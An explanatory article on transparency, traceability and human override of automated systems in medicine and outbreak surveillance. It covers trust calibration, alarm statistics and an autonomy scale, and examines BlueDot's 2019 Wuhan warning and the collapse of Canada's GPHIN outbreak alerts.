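# Transparency, traceability and human override of automated decisions in medicine and epidemic warning

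## What it means to trace, question and stop an automated decision

Automated decision systems in medicine and public health turn data about patients or populations into warnings, recommendations or actions. Hospitals use them to predict which patients will deteriorate and to read scans. Public health agencies use them to search news reports for the first signs of an outbreak. Some systems also dose insulin or renew prescriptions. All of them make mistakes, and the people who rely on them can rarely check the computation. Doctors, regulators and researchers therefore ask what people must be able to know about these decisions, what they must be able to reconstruct afterwards, and what they must be able to stop in time. Their answers usually involve transparency, explanation, traceability and human override, terms that people often use interchangeably.

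An invented case shows how tracing, questioning and stopping an automated decision differ. At 3:10 a.m., an alarm at a nurses' station indicates that the patient in bed 12 is at high risk of deteriorating within six hours. The nurse on duty can accept the alarm and phone the doctor, or dismiss it. The patient was sitting up and talking when she left the bedside fifteen minutes ago, so she dismisses it. At 7 a.m., the patient goes to intensive care.

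Transparency means that people affected by a system or responsible for it can get information on how it was built, how well it works and what it did. On this ward, that would include the kind of patients whose records trained the model and the share of deteriorating patients it misses. In 2024 the American regulator of medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published joint principles on transparency with its Canadian and British counterparts. According to the FDA's *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, information about risks and outcomes should reach everyone who deals with a device, including patients and payers.

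The nurse could have read all of that and still not known why the alarm went off for bed 12. For that she needs an explanation, which tells the user why a model gave a particular output. The screen might have listed a rising breathing rate and a falling blood pressure. Such a list does not guarantee that the output is right, but she can check it by counting the patient's breaths or looking for a slipped sensor.

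Traceability is the ability to reconstruct a particular decision afterwards, including the inputs, the software version, the output, and who did what with it. It depends on an audit log, which is a protected, time-stamped record of what a system and its users did. When the hospital reviews the night, the log should show which measurements reached the model, what risk it calculated, when the alarm appeared and when the nurse dismissed it. A hospital can have transparency without traceability if it holds a thorough published evaluation of the alarm but no record of bed 12. It can also have a complete record of bed 12 without knowing how the model works.

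Human override means that a person rejects, changes or stops what an automated system recommends or does. A nurse can override an alarm and be wrong, so the power to override does not guarantee a better decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that a person's capacity to intervene depends on understanding enough to see that something needs doing and having enough control to do it. They warn of an illusion of control where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A nurse with ten seconds for each alarm may be in that position even if the override button works.

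The nurse can also reject one alarm without being able to see that the model has been growing less accurate for a year because the hospital now admits different patients. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight, which European law requires for high-risk AI, into layers. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient's scan in real time. A system designer watches results across many patients and retrains the model when its accuracy drifts, while a compliance officer enforces the rules and can order retraining. If one of them switches the system off, the ward needs a fallback, which is whatever takes over and keeps the patient or the public safe when an automated system stops. Here the fallback would be regular rounds of measurements by hand, provided the ward still has the staff and the habit of doing them.

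### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system and the people who run it. Trustworthiness depends on how accurate the model is, how well the sensors are maintained, and whether somebody is ready to act on reported errors. A survey in which nurses praise an alarm measures their trust in it, and is weak evidence of whether the alarm is trustworthy.

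*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust, defining it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance can diverge at any step. A nurse may trust an alarm but have no time to act on it, or distrust it but phone the doctor anyway because the hospital's rules require it. Counting clicks on "accept" therefore measures reliance but doesn't show whether people trust the system.

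Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. People who trust a system too much tend to follow it further than its performance warrants, which is called over-reliance. Too little trust tends to lead to under-reliance, where people reject help that would have been good. Lee and See give examples of both from outside medicine. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered.

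The words "in the case at hand" matter because a system's reliability can vary from one group of patients to another. Suppose the ward alarm works well for patients with pneumonia and badly for patients recovering from surgery. A nurse whose trust matches its average performance will rely on it too little for the first group and too much for the second. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely trust follows changes in a machine's capability, and "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or component. Of the oversight tasks that Gaube and colleagues list, taking over when a system fails is the least demanding. Spotting a wrong output and deciding whether to override it is harder. The hardest is doing that while leaving correct outputs alone, which means relying on the system more where it works well and less where it doesn't.

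Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems the system did not flag. Definitions usually mention the first form. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, for instance, describes users who defer to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. The second form is easier to overlook. If no alarm sounds for a patient, the nurse may skip a check she would otherwise have made, and nothing on the screen will show that she relied on the software.

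A clinician's ability to question software's output may depend on when they see it. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician reviews the case before seeing the output, from a concurrent one, in which the output is available from the start. Only the sequential workflow guarantees an independent opinion to compare with the output, but it requires the clinician to review every case in full.

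### Misses and false alarms

Measuring an alarm's reliability requires at least two numbers. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that a system flags. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged cases that are true cases.

Sensitivity = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

Positive predictive value = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

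A true positive is a flagged patient who deteriorates, a false negative is a deteriorating patient whom the system missed, and a false positive, or false alarm, is a flagged patient who does not deteriorate. When an event is rare, so many people are unaffected that even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than true ones.

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 20 will deteriorate. An alarm with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of them. If it also goes off for 10% of the other 980, it produces 98 false alarms, and its positive predictive value is 18 ÷ 116, or about 16%. Move the same software to a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients deteriorate. It now gives 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, and the value rises to 69%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, false alarm rate *f* and a share *p* of patients who will deteriorate:

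Positive predictive value = *s* × *p* ÷ (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

A figure from one hospital may therefore not hold at another, even if the software is identical and distinguishes the two groups of patients equally well. This is one reason to ask for external validation, in which researchers, ideally independent ones, test a model on patients or events from outside its developer's data.

A hospital can also change the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A lower threshold catches more true cases but usually causes more false alarms. The nurse notices false alarms every night, whereas a missed case is discovered, if at all, only when somebody reviews the records. Frequent false alarms contribute to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings because most of them prove unimportant. This habit is understandable, since with a positive predictive value of 16%, a nurse who dismisses every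 alarm without looking will be right about five times out of six, but she will also dismiss every true case the alarm catches.

### Signals and alerts in epidemic warning

Much of health agencies' surveillance is indicator-based, meaning that clinics report counts of defined diseases at fixed intervals, and counts above a threshold need attention. Event-based surveillance searches news, reports and rumours for events that may threaten public health. It can pick up a disease that nobody has yet named or put on a reporting form, as when the Canadian company BlueDot noticed reports of pneumonia in Wuhan in December 2019.

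The World Health Organization's *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022) sets out how staff should handle a report of a possible health threat. Suppose a local newspaper reports that seven people are in hospital with an unusual pneumonia and that two have died. Staff first screen out duplicates and irrelevant items. A report that passes this screening is a signal, an unassessed sign of a possible event. Staff then verify it, ideally within 24 hours, by contacting the source, looking for independent reports and asking whether the clinical details are credible. A verified signal becomes an event. Trained staff then assess the event, ideally within another 48 hours, by considering the hazard, who has been exposed to it, and the local context, such as vaccination coverage or crowding. An event becomes an alert only if it then calls for an investigation, a response or a communication.

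In this vocabulary, a program that scans the news and sends out a notice has produced at most a signal. WHO notes that the Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response strategy, by contrast, calls the first, unverified sign an "alert". Hospital staff also use the word for unverified software outputs when they speak of "alert fatigue". A claim that a system "alerted" the world to an outbreak therefore does not establish whether anyone had checked the information and judged that it required action.

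Sensitivity and positive predictive value can also be used to evaluate epidemic warning systems, though they can be difficult to measure. WHO's *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014) defines sensitivity as the share of all health risks in a given period that surveillance detected, and positive predictive value as the probability that a raw signal corresponds to a genuine risk. Specificity, the share of non-events that a system does not flag, usually can't be measured because that would require collecting and counting a large amount of irrelevant information. Even positive predictive value requires detailed records of every signal, including false ones.

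Here transparency depends on the records that traceability provides. The signal log that WHO recommends has fields for the source and date of each signal, the outcome of verification and the reason for discarding it. An agency that records only confirmed outbreaks cannot work out how many false leads its staff chased to find them. Many emergency surveillance networks handle more than 100 signals a week, and WHO warns that where the capacity to manage them is inadequate, overwhelmed staff may miss real events.

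### How far the software may act

So far, the software has provided information and a person has acted on it. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, proposes five levels of autonomy for cases where that division of labour changes. Each level defines how far a system may act without approval of the individual case. The level names below come from the paper, with examples added for illustration.

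| Level | Name | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | A screen shows how a patient's kidney function has changed over a week. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The program recommends a lower dose of an antibiotic, and the doctor writes the order. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The program writes the order for the lower dose and holds it until the doctor approves. |
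| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The program orders a repeat blood test whenever a result falls within a preset range, and nobody approves the individual order. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The program runs a patient's blood pressure treatment over months and changes drugs, doses and its own plan as the patient responds. |

Each level applies to one task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. The alarm for bed 12 is at A1 because the nurse has to phone the doctor herself. It would be at A2 if accepting the alarm released a ready-made order for blood tests, and at A3 if the system sent the order without her. The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say independent researchers still have to test whether different assessors would assign the same levels. The same number can also mean different things on different scales. Level 2 in *A six-level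 clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* is advisory, which is closer to A1 than to A2.

Two boundaries on the scale matter most. One is between A1 and A2, where software begins to prepare an action that needs only approval. Liu and Liu require that approval to be explicit, informed and specific to the case before anything goes out. But the doctor is now checking an order instead of composing one, and automation bias becomes more likely because agreeing takes a click while disagreeing takes thought and typing. Zhai (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, accepts this kind of preparation as a way to give clinicians back some of the attention that digital paperwork takes from them. Zhai's imagined "AI Resident" assembles low-risk, protocol-bound work for review, with links to its sources. Zhai also wants "cognitive friction" at high-risk steps so that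 the clinician has to stop and think, though this uses up some of the time that the software saved.

At A3, unlike A2, software acts without anyone approving the individual case, though a person may have approved the rules in advance. To override an action, someone must first notice the error, then interrupt the action or undo it. In *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, Liu and Liu (2026) argue that the authority given to a machine that physically moves or treats patients should depend on both its competence and whether people can recover from its failures. Recovery depends on whether people can detect a failure, interrupt it, and reverse or clinically compensate for its effects, and on whether the possible harm is limited. People need to be able to intervene while they can still change the outcome.

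An unnecessary blood test does little lasting harm, but a doctor cannot take back a drug already in the bloodstream and can at best counteract it. Stopping an automated treatment can also be dangerous if the patient depends on it and no fallback is ready. As an alternative to full shutdown, Liu and Liu provide for withholding or downgrading a system's authority when the conditions that justified that authority fail. A program that used to order blood tests by itself would then prepare the orders and wait for a doctor, who would need time to read them.

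## BlueDot and the warning about pneumonia in Wuhan

On 31 December 2019 BlueDot, a Toronto company with about 40 employees, notified its clients of cases of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The disease was COVID-19, and the notice became a famous example of artificial intelligence detecting an outbreak. BlueDot's software only supplied information (level A0 on Liu and Liu's scale). Health officials, airlines and hospitals had to decide how much weight to give a warning from a private company's system and how to respond. Anyone who has since considered buying such a system has had to judge how much to conclude from that one success.

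Kamran Khan, the company's founder, is an infectious disease physician who worked in Toronto in 2003, when SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease, killed 44 people there. In its published history, BlueDot traces its origins to that outbreak and to a research programme on air travel and disease that Khan launched in 2008. The company still looks for reports of disease and then works out where travellers might carry it.

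### From a news article to a notice

In 2019 BlueDot's software searched official reports, professional forums and news sites every 15 minutes, in 65 languages, for signs of about 150 diseases, according to AFP's *How a Canadian start-up used AI to track China virus*. CTV News put the volume at more than 100,000 articles a day. Many articles that mention a disease have nothing to do with an outbreak. The software had to learn, for example, to tell anthrax from the heavy metal band Anthrax, Khan said in CBS News' *The computer algorithm that was among the first to detect the coronavirus*.

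Khan and four co-authors had described the filtering a few months earlier in *Development of a global infectious disease activity database using natural language processing* (Feldman, Thomas-Bachli and colleagues, 2019). They took articles from GDELT, a database that collects news from more than 25,000 outlets and tags each article with the diseases it mentions. Their program kept articles tagged with one of 114 diseases and syndromes, translated the titles into English, and dropped any article whose title contained neither the disease's name nor a known alternative. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories, then separated titles about current disease activity from the rest. For example, it should keep a report of new measles cases in a town but reject an article on how measles vaccines work.

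Clinical experts then corrected the classifier's mistakes every day, checked that a cluster of articles described a single event, and recorded cases and deaths by place. In the company's live service, a team that included physicians, veterinarians and epidemiologists reviewed the candidates. Khan told CTV News that once the staff thought a threat was legitimate, they entered it into a platform that connected automatically to air travel data. The platform mapped where the outbreak might spread next, and BlueDot notified clients in the places where most travellers would land.

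BlueDot's software selected which of the day's articles staff would see and calculated which cities were most exposed. Staff judged whether a report was credible and important. They could easily overrule the software when it flagged something trivial, because the article was in front of them, but overruling it was harder when it discarded something important. In the 2019 study, staff reviewed the rejected articles once a month, which may be often enough to improve a classifier but is too slow to recover a missed warning about a fast outbreak in time.

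On 31 December the software picked up a Chinese-language article about 27 people with pneumonia, and AFP reports that it matched the phrases "pneumonia" and "cause unknown". The parallel with SARS came from the staff, who saw it immediately, according to Pressman (2020) in *How A.I. is aiding the coronavirus fight*. Khan has never claimed that they foresaw a pandemic. He told CTV News that they "knew it had the ingredients to become something".

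### What the company's study measured

About 20 people labelled 8,322 article titles for the 2019 study, with two people working separately on each batch. Feldman and colleagues trained the classifier on 6,051 of the titles and tested it on the other 2,271. Of the test articles, 31% concerned current disease activity. Among the articles the classifier selected, that share rose to 86.1% (its precision), but it missed about 11% of the relevant articles (its recall was 88.8%).

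The results behind these averages vary widely by disease. The classifier found only 43% of the relevant articles on the most dangerous form of malaria. It found all the relevant articles on hepatitis C, but half of the articles it flagged were irrelevant, because only 4% of the hepatitis C articles concerned current activity. Similarly, when few patients on a ward deteriorate, many of the ward's alarms are false. Some of these results are based on only a few dozen articles each.

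More seriously, the study offers little evidence on how reliably the software would catch a disease that nobody had named, although BlueDot became famous for doing so in Wuhan. Before the test, the researchers removed every title that did not name a disease, so the recall of 88.8% excludes relevant articles that the earlier filters had thrown away. The diseases with their own results are familiar ones such as measles, cholera and Ebola. For diseases too rare in the news to have their own training data, recall was 84% and precision 70% in a small sample.

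Feldman and colleagues also tested the whole system against outbreaks. WHO had reported 37 of them in its Disease Outbreak News between July 2017 and June 2018. Online media had covered 89% of these before WHO did, and the system had detected 94% of the ones that the media covered. The often-repeated 94% therefore leaves out the outbreaks that no newspaper had reported. The share of all the outbreaks is lower:

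0.89 × 0.94 ≈ 0.84

University of Toronto Magazine's *A Sentinel for Global Health* gives the counts behind the percentages. Of 37 outbreaks, the media missed four and the system missed two more, so it detected 31. That is a good result for software that scans the news, but with so few outbreaks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 69% to 92%.

In the study, the first online article about an outbreak appeared an average of 43.4 days before WHO's report. The lead varied widely. It was shorter than 9.5 days for a quarter of the outbreaks and longer than 61 days for another quarter. These figures show how early local journalists reported the outbreaks. BlueDot's software could pass on that early warning if it found the article and if somebody recognised its importance. The researchers also made the comparison afterwards, when they knew which outbreaks to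 look for, whereas an analyst working at the time would not have known.

The end date of the comparison is questionable too. WHO verifies and assesses an event before it publishes a report, so the publication date can fall well after WHO learned of the event, and even after a response has begun. A comparison with that date shows how much sooner the public might have heard something, but not how much sooner anyone could have acted or whether WHO already knew.

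The study also doesn't count false alarms per outbreak. The 86.1% precision refers to articles, and an article can correctly report current disease but describe a routine cluster that will fade within a week. Khan told University of Toronto Magazine that many outbreaks appear every day and that the vast majority stay small. Because the test starts from WHO's list of important outbreaks, it can't show how many notices BlueDot sends for each outbreak that turns out to matter, which a client would want to know.

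*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the Korean disease control agency's use of another system, WHO's news-scanning platform Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), from June to October 2023. Staff identified 425 events in 99,945 articles, or one event for every 235 articles. They found eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them, which is one early detection for about every 53 events recorded. The other events were not all false alarms, since an agency may want to know about an outbreak that WHO has already listed, but a buyer can use a figure like this to judge how much staff time an early warning takes.

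### From the Wuhan notices to WHO's statement

The first written warnings came from Wuhan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, the city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices on 30 December about pneumonia linked to a seafood market, and the notices leaked online. Local doctors were already exchanging messages about the cases.

Outside China, two free services reacted within hours. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, scans news and social media automatically. The Program for Monitoring Emerging Diseases, or ProMED, relies on volunteers to send in reports and on medically trained editors to check and annotate them. The American news agency AP has reconstructed what both services did that evening, and the archived text of ProMED's *Undiagnosed pneumonia* (2019) is time-stamped. WHO's timeline of the following days, *Listings of WHO's response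 to COVID-19* (2020), gives dates in Geneva time but mostly no hours. The other times below are North American Eastern time, 13 hours behind Wuhan.

| Date and time | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December, about 7 p.m. | ProMED | Marjorie Pollack, an editor in New York, starts to check a report that a contact has emailed to her. |
| 30 December, 11:12 p.m. | HealthMap | The software publishes an alert about unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan and rates its seriousness 3 out of 5. |
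| 30 December, 11:59 p.m. | ProMED | The editors publish a report with 27 cases, 7 of them critical. |
| 31 December, hour unknown | WHO | The office in China finds a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website. EIOS picks up ProMED's report. |
| 31 December, about 10 a.m. | BlueDot | The software finds an article about 27 cases. |
| 31 December, by about noon | BlueDot | The company sends its notice to clients. |
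| 1 January | WHO | Staff ask the Chinese authorities for information. |
| 3 January | WHO | Chinese officials reply. |
| 4 January | WHO | A tweet makes the cluster public. |
| 5 January | WHO | Member states receive a detailed notice, and the first Disease Outbreak News report appears. |
| 9 January | WHO | A statement attributes the outbreak to a new coronavirus. |

The times reported for BlueDot are the least certain. CTV News reports that the software spotted the article at 10 a.m., whereas AFP reports that it found the article in the early morning and that the notice went out at 10. The table's "noon" is based on CBS News's report that the notice went out within two hours of detection. Malik (2020) dates the detection to 30 December, while the company dates it to the 31st.

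### Five days or nine

The table shows why published figures for BlueDot's lead over WHO differ. WHO's tweet came four days after 31 December, its first outbreak report five days after and its coronavirus statement nine days after. BlueDot claims "five days" in its company history and "nearly a week" elsewhere on the same page. The University of Toronto's *U of T's Kamran Khan on how his startup used AI* gives nine days. The Hoover Institution (2021), an American research institute, put the lead of the three outside warnings of 30 and 31 December at ten days.

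The claim of a nine-day lead seems to come from a mistake about WHO's announcement on 9 January. Niiler's *Wired* story, *An AI Epidemiologist Sent the First Warnings of the Wuhan Virus*, said that WHO notified the public of a cluster of pneumonia cases that day. But WHO had already done so on 4 and 5 January. Its 9 January statement (WHO, 2020) reported a preliminary finding by Chinese scientists that the cause was a new coronavirus. No news-scanning system had identified a virus, so it makes little sense to measure BlueDot's lead against that statement.

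Five days is the better figure for the gap between the company's notice and WHO's first full public report. But WHO's staff found the cluster on the same day as BlueDot, so the gap doesn't measure how long BlueDot knew something that WHO didn't. The timeline gives no hour for WHO's discovery, so we can't tell from it who was first. WHO then spent the five days asking China for details, activating its emergency team and informing its partner organisations. BlueDot could write to its clients within two hours because it had much less to establish first. A private company risks little by sending out "this looks like SARS and may be nothing", while a statement from WHO may affect trade and travel. Clients who wanted the earliest possible hint had good reason to pay for one, but WHO's later statement served a different purpose.

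### Whether AI was first

HealthMap and ProMED both reported the outbreak before BlueDot did, although the University of Toronto's *U of T infectious disease expert's AI firm now part of Canada's* says that "BlueDot was the first to warn the world". BlueDot detected the article almost eleven hours after HealthMap's alert and ten hours after ProMED's report. The alert and the report were both public, whereas BlueDot wrote to its clients. Canada's government-run news-scanning network also picked up the story on 30 December. *Pneumonia of unknown aetiology in Wuhan, China* (Bogoch, Watts and colleagues, 2020), which Khan co-wrote, cites ProMED for the first report of the outbreak.

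By AP's account, the first public alert outside China came from HealthMap's software, about half an hour before ProMED's post, or 47 minutes before it if ProMED's timestamp uses the same clock. But Pollack had begun work four hours before HealthMap's alert, and she and her colleagues spent the evening looking for confirmation. Their post reported that a Chinese journalist had called the city's health hotline and confirmed that the leaked notice was genuine. It also gave the hospitals' definition of a case, which included fever and no clear improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. The moderator, who had also handled reports on SARS, wrote that the chatter was "very reminiscent" of the rumours that had accompanied that outbreak, and asked whether anyone had tested for influenza, SARS or legionnaires' disease.

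HealthMap's alert was terse, and its rating of 3 out of 5 put it below the level for serious diseases. According to AP, HealthMap's researchers took days to recognise its importance. In WHO's terms both messages were signals, but ProMED's editors had begun to verify theirs and asked readers to help finish the verification. Although ProMED's message was slower, someone deciding on New Year's Eve whether to call a colleague back from holiday would have learned far more from it.

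Researchers who later studied the sequence did not agree that the software was ahead. *Monitoring online media reports for early detection of unknown diseases* (Valentin, Mercier and colleagues, 2020) compared ProMED, HealthMap and the French system PADI-web, and found that ProMED was the earliest, one day ahead of the official notification. The study did not test BlueDot. A difference of half an hour can easily depend on which item a researcher counts as the first signal.

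The contest is also artificial, because the systems depend on one another. HealthMap helps to run ProMED's website, and BlueDot often incorporates ProMED's reports. WHO's automated platform picked up the cluster from a post written by people. All of them depended on doctors in Wuhan who noticed that their patients were unusual, and on whoever leaked the notices. The news was public by the end of 31 December, when CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 31, 2019* (2019), a free bulletin from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported the 27 cases, citing officials in Hong Kong.

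### The forecast from flight data

BlueDot's second claim is that it predicted where the virus would go. Anyone can check this forecast, unlike the notice, because Bogoch and colleagues published it. They submitted their paper on 8 January and it appeared on the 14th. They used airline data to count the passengers who had flown from Wuhan to each city between January and March 2018, including those who changed planes on the way, and assumed that the same routes would carry the most risk in 2020. Bangkok came first with 41,080 passengers, followed by Hong Kong with 23,707, Tokyo with 20,001 and Taipei with 17,645. The paper also listed an index of each country's capacity to manage an epidemic, from 0 to 1. Bogoch and colleagues found it reassuring that most of the leading destinations scored well.

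The top of the ranking predicted the first exported cases well. Thailand reported the first confirmed case outside China on 13 January, and Japan reported the second on the 15th. The list was less useful to governments further away because none of its 20 cities were in North America or Europe. The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January, and France confirmed its first three on the 24th. Khan told CBS News that BlueDot had also analysed travel from Wuhan to California and New York on 31 December, but the company had no American clients at the time, and that analysis is not in the paper.

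The forecast was a table of passenger numbers, with no estimate of how many people in Wuhan were infected and no probability for any city. Without probabilities, nobody can check whether places with a stated risk of 30% received cases about 30% of the time. The researchers also already knew that doctors in Singapore, Hong Kong and Seoul were investigating sick travellers from Wuhan, although no laboratory had yet linked those illnesses to the outbreak. A country finds its first case only if it tests for one, so the order of confirmed cases partly reflects where doctors were testing.

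Metabiota, a rival company in San Francisco, had similar success with the same idea. Pressman quotes a director there as saying that the four countries at the top of its ranking on 14 January were the first four to receive cases. Thailand had announced its case the day before. The two companies' similar results suggest that flight data are a sensible guide to the first weeks of an epidemic and that people don't need a special algorithm to interpret them.

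Later claims about BlueDot's forecasts are harder to test. The University of Toronto credited the company with predicting the next 11 cities that the virus would reach, and CBS News reported that it had used location data from mobile phones to identify 12 of the 20 cities that would suffer first. The two counts may come from different lists with different definitions of success. AFP noted that Bangkok, Taipei, Singapore, Tokyo and Hong Kong had all reported cases by the time of its article, but a pandemic eventually reaches almost every large city, so almost any forecast of that sort would come true. The method was also soon out of date, because passenger numbers from 2018 no longer matched how people travelled once China stopped flights out of Wuhan in late January.

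### What an outsider can check

Anyone can still read ProMED's post, with its archive number, its sources and the moderator's doubts. BlueDot's notice went to clients, who included public health officials in 12 countries, and public accounts of it rest largely on interviews with Khan, so even the hour it was sent is disputed. A time-stamped copy would settle that and show how strongly the notice was worded. The wording is of more interest, because a notice that listed Wuhan alongside ten other clusters would deserve less credit than one that singled it out.

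An outsider could still learn little about BlueDot's reliability from a copy of one successful notice. Judging it would require all the notices from a given period, including those about outbreaks that came to nothing, and a list of important outbreaks for which BlueDot sent none. The company's log of discarded candidates would also help show whether the software or the people reviewing its output caused a miss. From one famous success, the public cannot tell whether a system is usually right or sends so many warnings that some must come true. The AP story compares systems of this kind to car alarms, which go off easily and which people sometimes ignore.

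An earlier system, Google Flu Trends, used people's Google searches to estimate how much influenza was circulating. Google launched it in 2008 but did not publish the search terms it used, so outside researchers could not rebuild the calculation or see why the estimates might drift. The service greatly overestimated the 2013 season. According to Pressman, one cause was Google's own effort to help people search for health information, which changed what they searched for and distorted the estimates. Google closed the service in 2015 and passed its technology to other organisations, including HealthMap.

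Google published its influenza estimates as numbers, so experts could compare each one with official figures when those came in. Critics found the error this way without seeing the search terms. Outsiders can't check BlueDot's warnings like this, because the warnings are private and concern rare events. If outsiders had a full record of the warnings, they could score them without BlueDot's source code, which would be much less useful on its own.

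The scientific papers partly provide this, although people at BlueDot wrote much of them. Bogoch and colleagues disclosed that four of the six authors, including Khan, worked at BlueDot and that a fifth had consulted for it. Feldman and colleagues declared no competing interests, even though Khan had founded the company that uses the method. Neither paper externally validates BlueDot's live service.

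Khan first defends the approach by pointing to the volume of material. A team of a few dozen people cannot read 100,000 articles a day in 65 languages, so without a classifier most of them would realistically go unread. He presents the software as an aid to experts rather than a replacement. In an interview summarised by the University of Toronto, he said its job is to "find the needles in the haystack and present them to our team". He also points out that governments sometimes delay or suppress bad news, which makes unofficial sources valuable despite their errors. These are sound arguments for using software to choose what people read first, whether or not BlueDot spotted the outbreak before others did on New Year's Eve.

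At least one client thought that BlueDot's notice had made a difference. Michael Gardam, an infectious disease physician at Humber River Hospital in Toronto, told CBS News that it let him start preparing early and get colleagues thinking about supplies and how busy they might be. A month and a half later, protective equipment was very hard to buy. ProMED had sent its subscribers the same basic facts for free half a day before BlueDot, so the hospital may have gained less from BlueDot's speed than from having a source that its staff took seriously. A false alarm would have wasted little, perhaps an hour of planning and some extra masks. When so little would be wasted, a hospital can reasonably act on a warning that it cannot fully inspect, provided it checks other sources before doing anything expensive.

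Since the 2019 study, which used news articles, BlueDot has added government health websites, reports from medical communities and reports from its own clients to its sources, according to University of Toronto Magazine. In 2022 it published two papers on the spread of mpox. In 2023 it launched a new version of its surveillance engine that uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Clients can now question the system in everyday language, and Khan says that people are no longer needed to produce routine reports with summaries, charts and simple analysis. A client reading such a report needs to know whether a person has checked it. Feldman and colleagues measured the recall and precision of an older classifier, which sorted translated headlines, so their results cannot be assumed to hold for the new engine.

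## Canada's outbreak alerts and the people who could hold them back

The Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) is the Canadian government's news-scanning service for outbreaks. Its staff picked up the story from Wuhan before BlueDot did, but they never sent an Alert, the email they use to warn foreign governments. By then Alerts had almost stopped. Staff sent only one in 2019, the year managers made them harder to approve.

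In November 2020 Canada's health minister asked for an independent review of GPHIN, and a panel of three people spent six months interviewing staff and reading internal documents. The public therefore knows much more about GPHIN than about BlueDot, including what can happen after an analyst notices something, whether or not a warning goes out.

### From 7,000 articles to an email

In 1994, television stations around the world reported pneumonic plague in Surat, India. Ronald St. John, a Canadian health official, concluded that somebody should monitor the news media for such events and pass the important ones to WHO. Canada's health department and WHO started a prototype monitoring system in 1997.

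According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021), the software collects about 7,000 articles a day in nine languages, counting traditional and simplified Chinese as two. Factiva, a commercial news service, supplies 84% of them. The software removes duplicates, sorts the articles into categories, translates them and scores their relevance, which eliminates about half. Analysts review the remaining 3,500 or so and put between 1,000 and 1,500 into a database. The agency had 11 analysts at the time of the review, so even if all of them had worked every shift, each would have had more than 300 articles a day to review.

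The analysts then choose the few items that deserve more attention. They have several ways to pass these on, which reach different people.

| Product | What it contains | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Report | Short summaries of 5 to 10 articles on a normal day, at 8:30 a.m. | Just under 500 officials in Canada |
| Special Report | A search on one event, sometimes with analysis | Whoever asked for it |
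| Alert | A link to one article about an event outside Canada | 982 subscribers, more than half of them abroad |
| Database | The articles that analysts kept | Just under 1,000 subscribers, who have to search it themselves |

Only the Alert goes directly to foreign officials by email. It contains no summary or recommendation. Analysts choose the article for each Alert using criteria from the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report health threats, and have only partly verified it. The panel pointed out that WHO would call the Alert a "signal", but GPHIN had been sending "Alerts" for more than a decade before WHO published its definitions in 2014.

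### How the Alerts stopped

According to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021), GPHIN's staff sent 887 Alerts in 2009 and 198 in 2013. They sent one in 2019, in May, and two in 2020. Comparing 2019 with 2009 is misleading, because most of the 2009 Alerts concerned the H1N1 influenza pandemic. 2013 was also unusual because of an outbreak of H7N9 bird flu. In most other years of that decade, staff sent between 21 and 90 Alerts. The 2019 total was 95% below even the lowest of those figures.

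The panel was sure that a quiet year for outbreaks did not explain the fall in Alerts. It concluded that somebody had given a direction to pause them, and that managers had raised the level of approval and lowered it again at least once. The panel dated one such change to early 2019. It saw correspondence in which the analysts and their director mentioned the change, but nobody had written down the new steps for approving an Alert or when they took effect. The panel also saw no document showing who had asked for the changes or why, and the people it interviewed gave conflicting accounts.

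The managers in Ottawa overrode a system of software and analysts by changing the conditions for every future warning, whereas a nurse who dismisses an alarm overrides only one output of a machine. This kind of human override can work without anyone refusing anything, because an analyst who knows that a proposal will have to go up several levels, and probably won't come back, may stop making proposals. A later reviewer who counts refusals will then find very few.

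The panel learned of three recent Alerts that analysts had proposed but that were never sent. Staff withdrew one after new information cast doubt on the original report while the Alert was waiting for approval. Another would have added nothing because local health authorities had already reported the event. The Director General decided against sending the third, and the panel received no reason.

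The first two decisions look sensible, which we can say only because somebody could still give the reasons. The third may have been sensible too, perhaps because the article was weak or the Director General knew something the analysts did not. Without a reason, nobody can tell, and the analysts cannot learn from the refusal what to propose next time.

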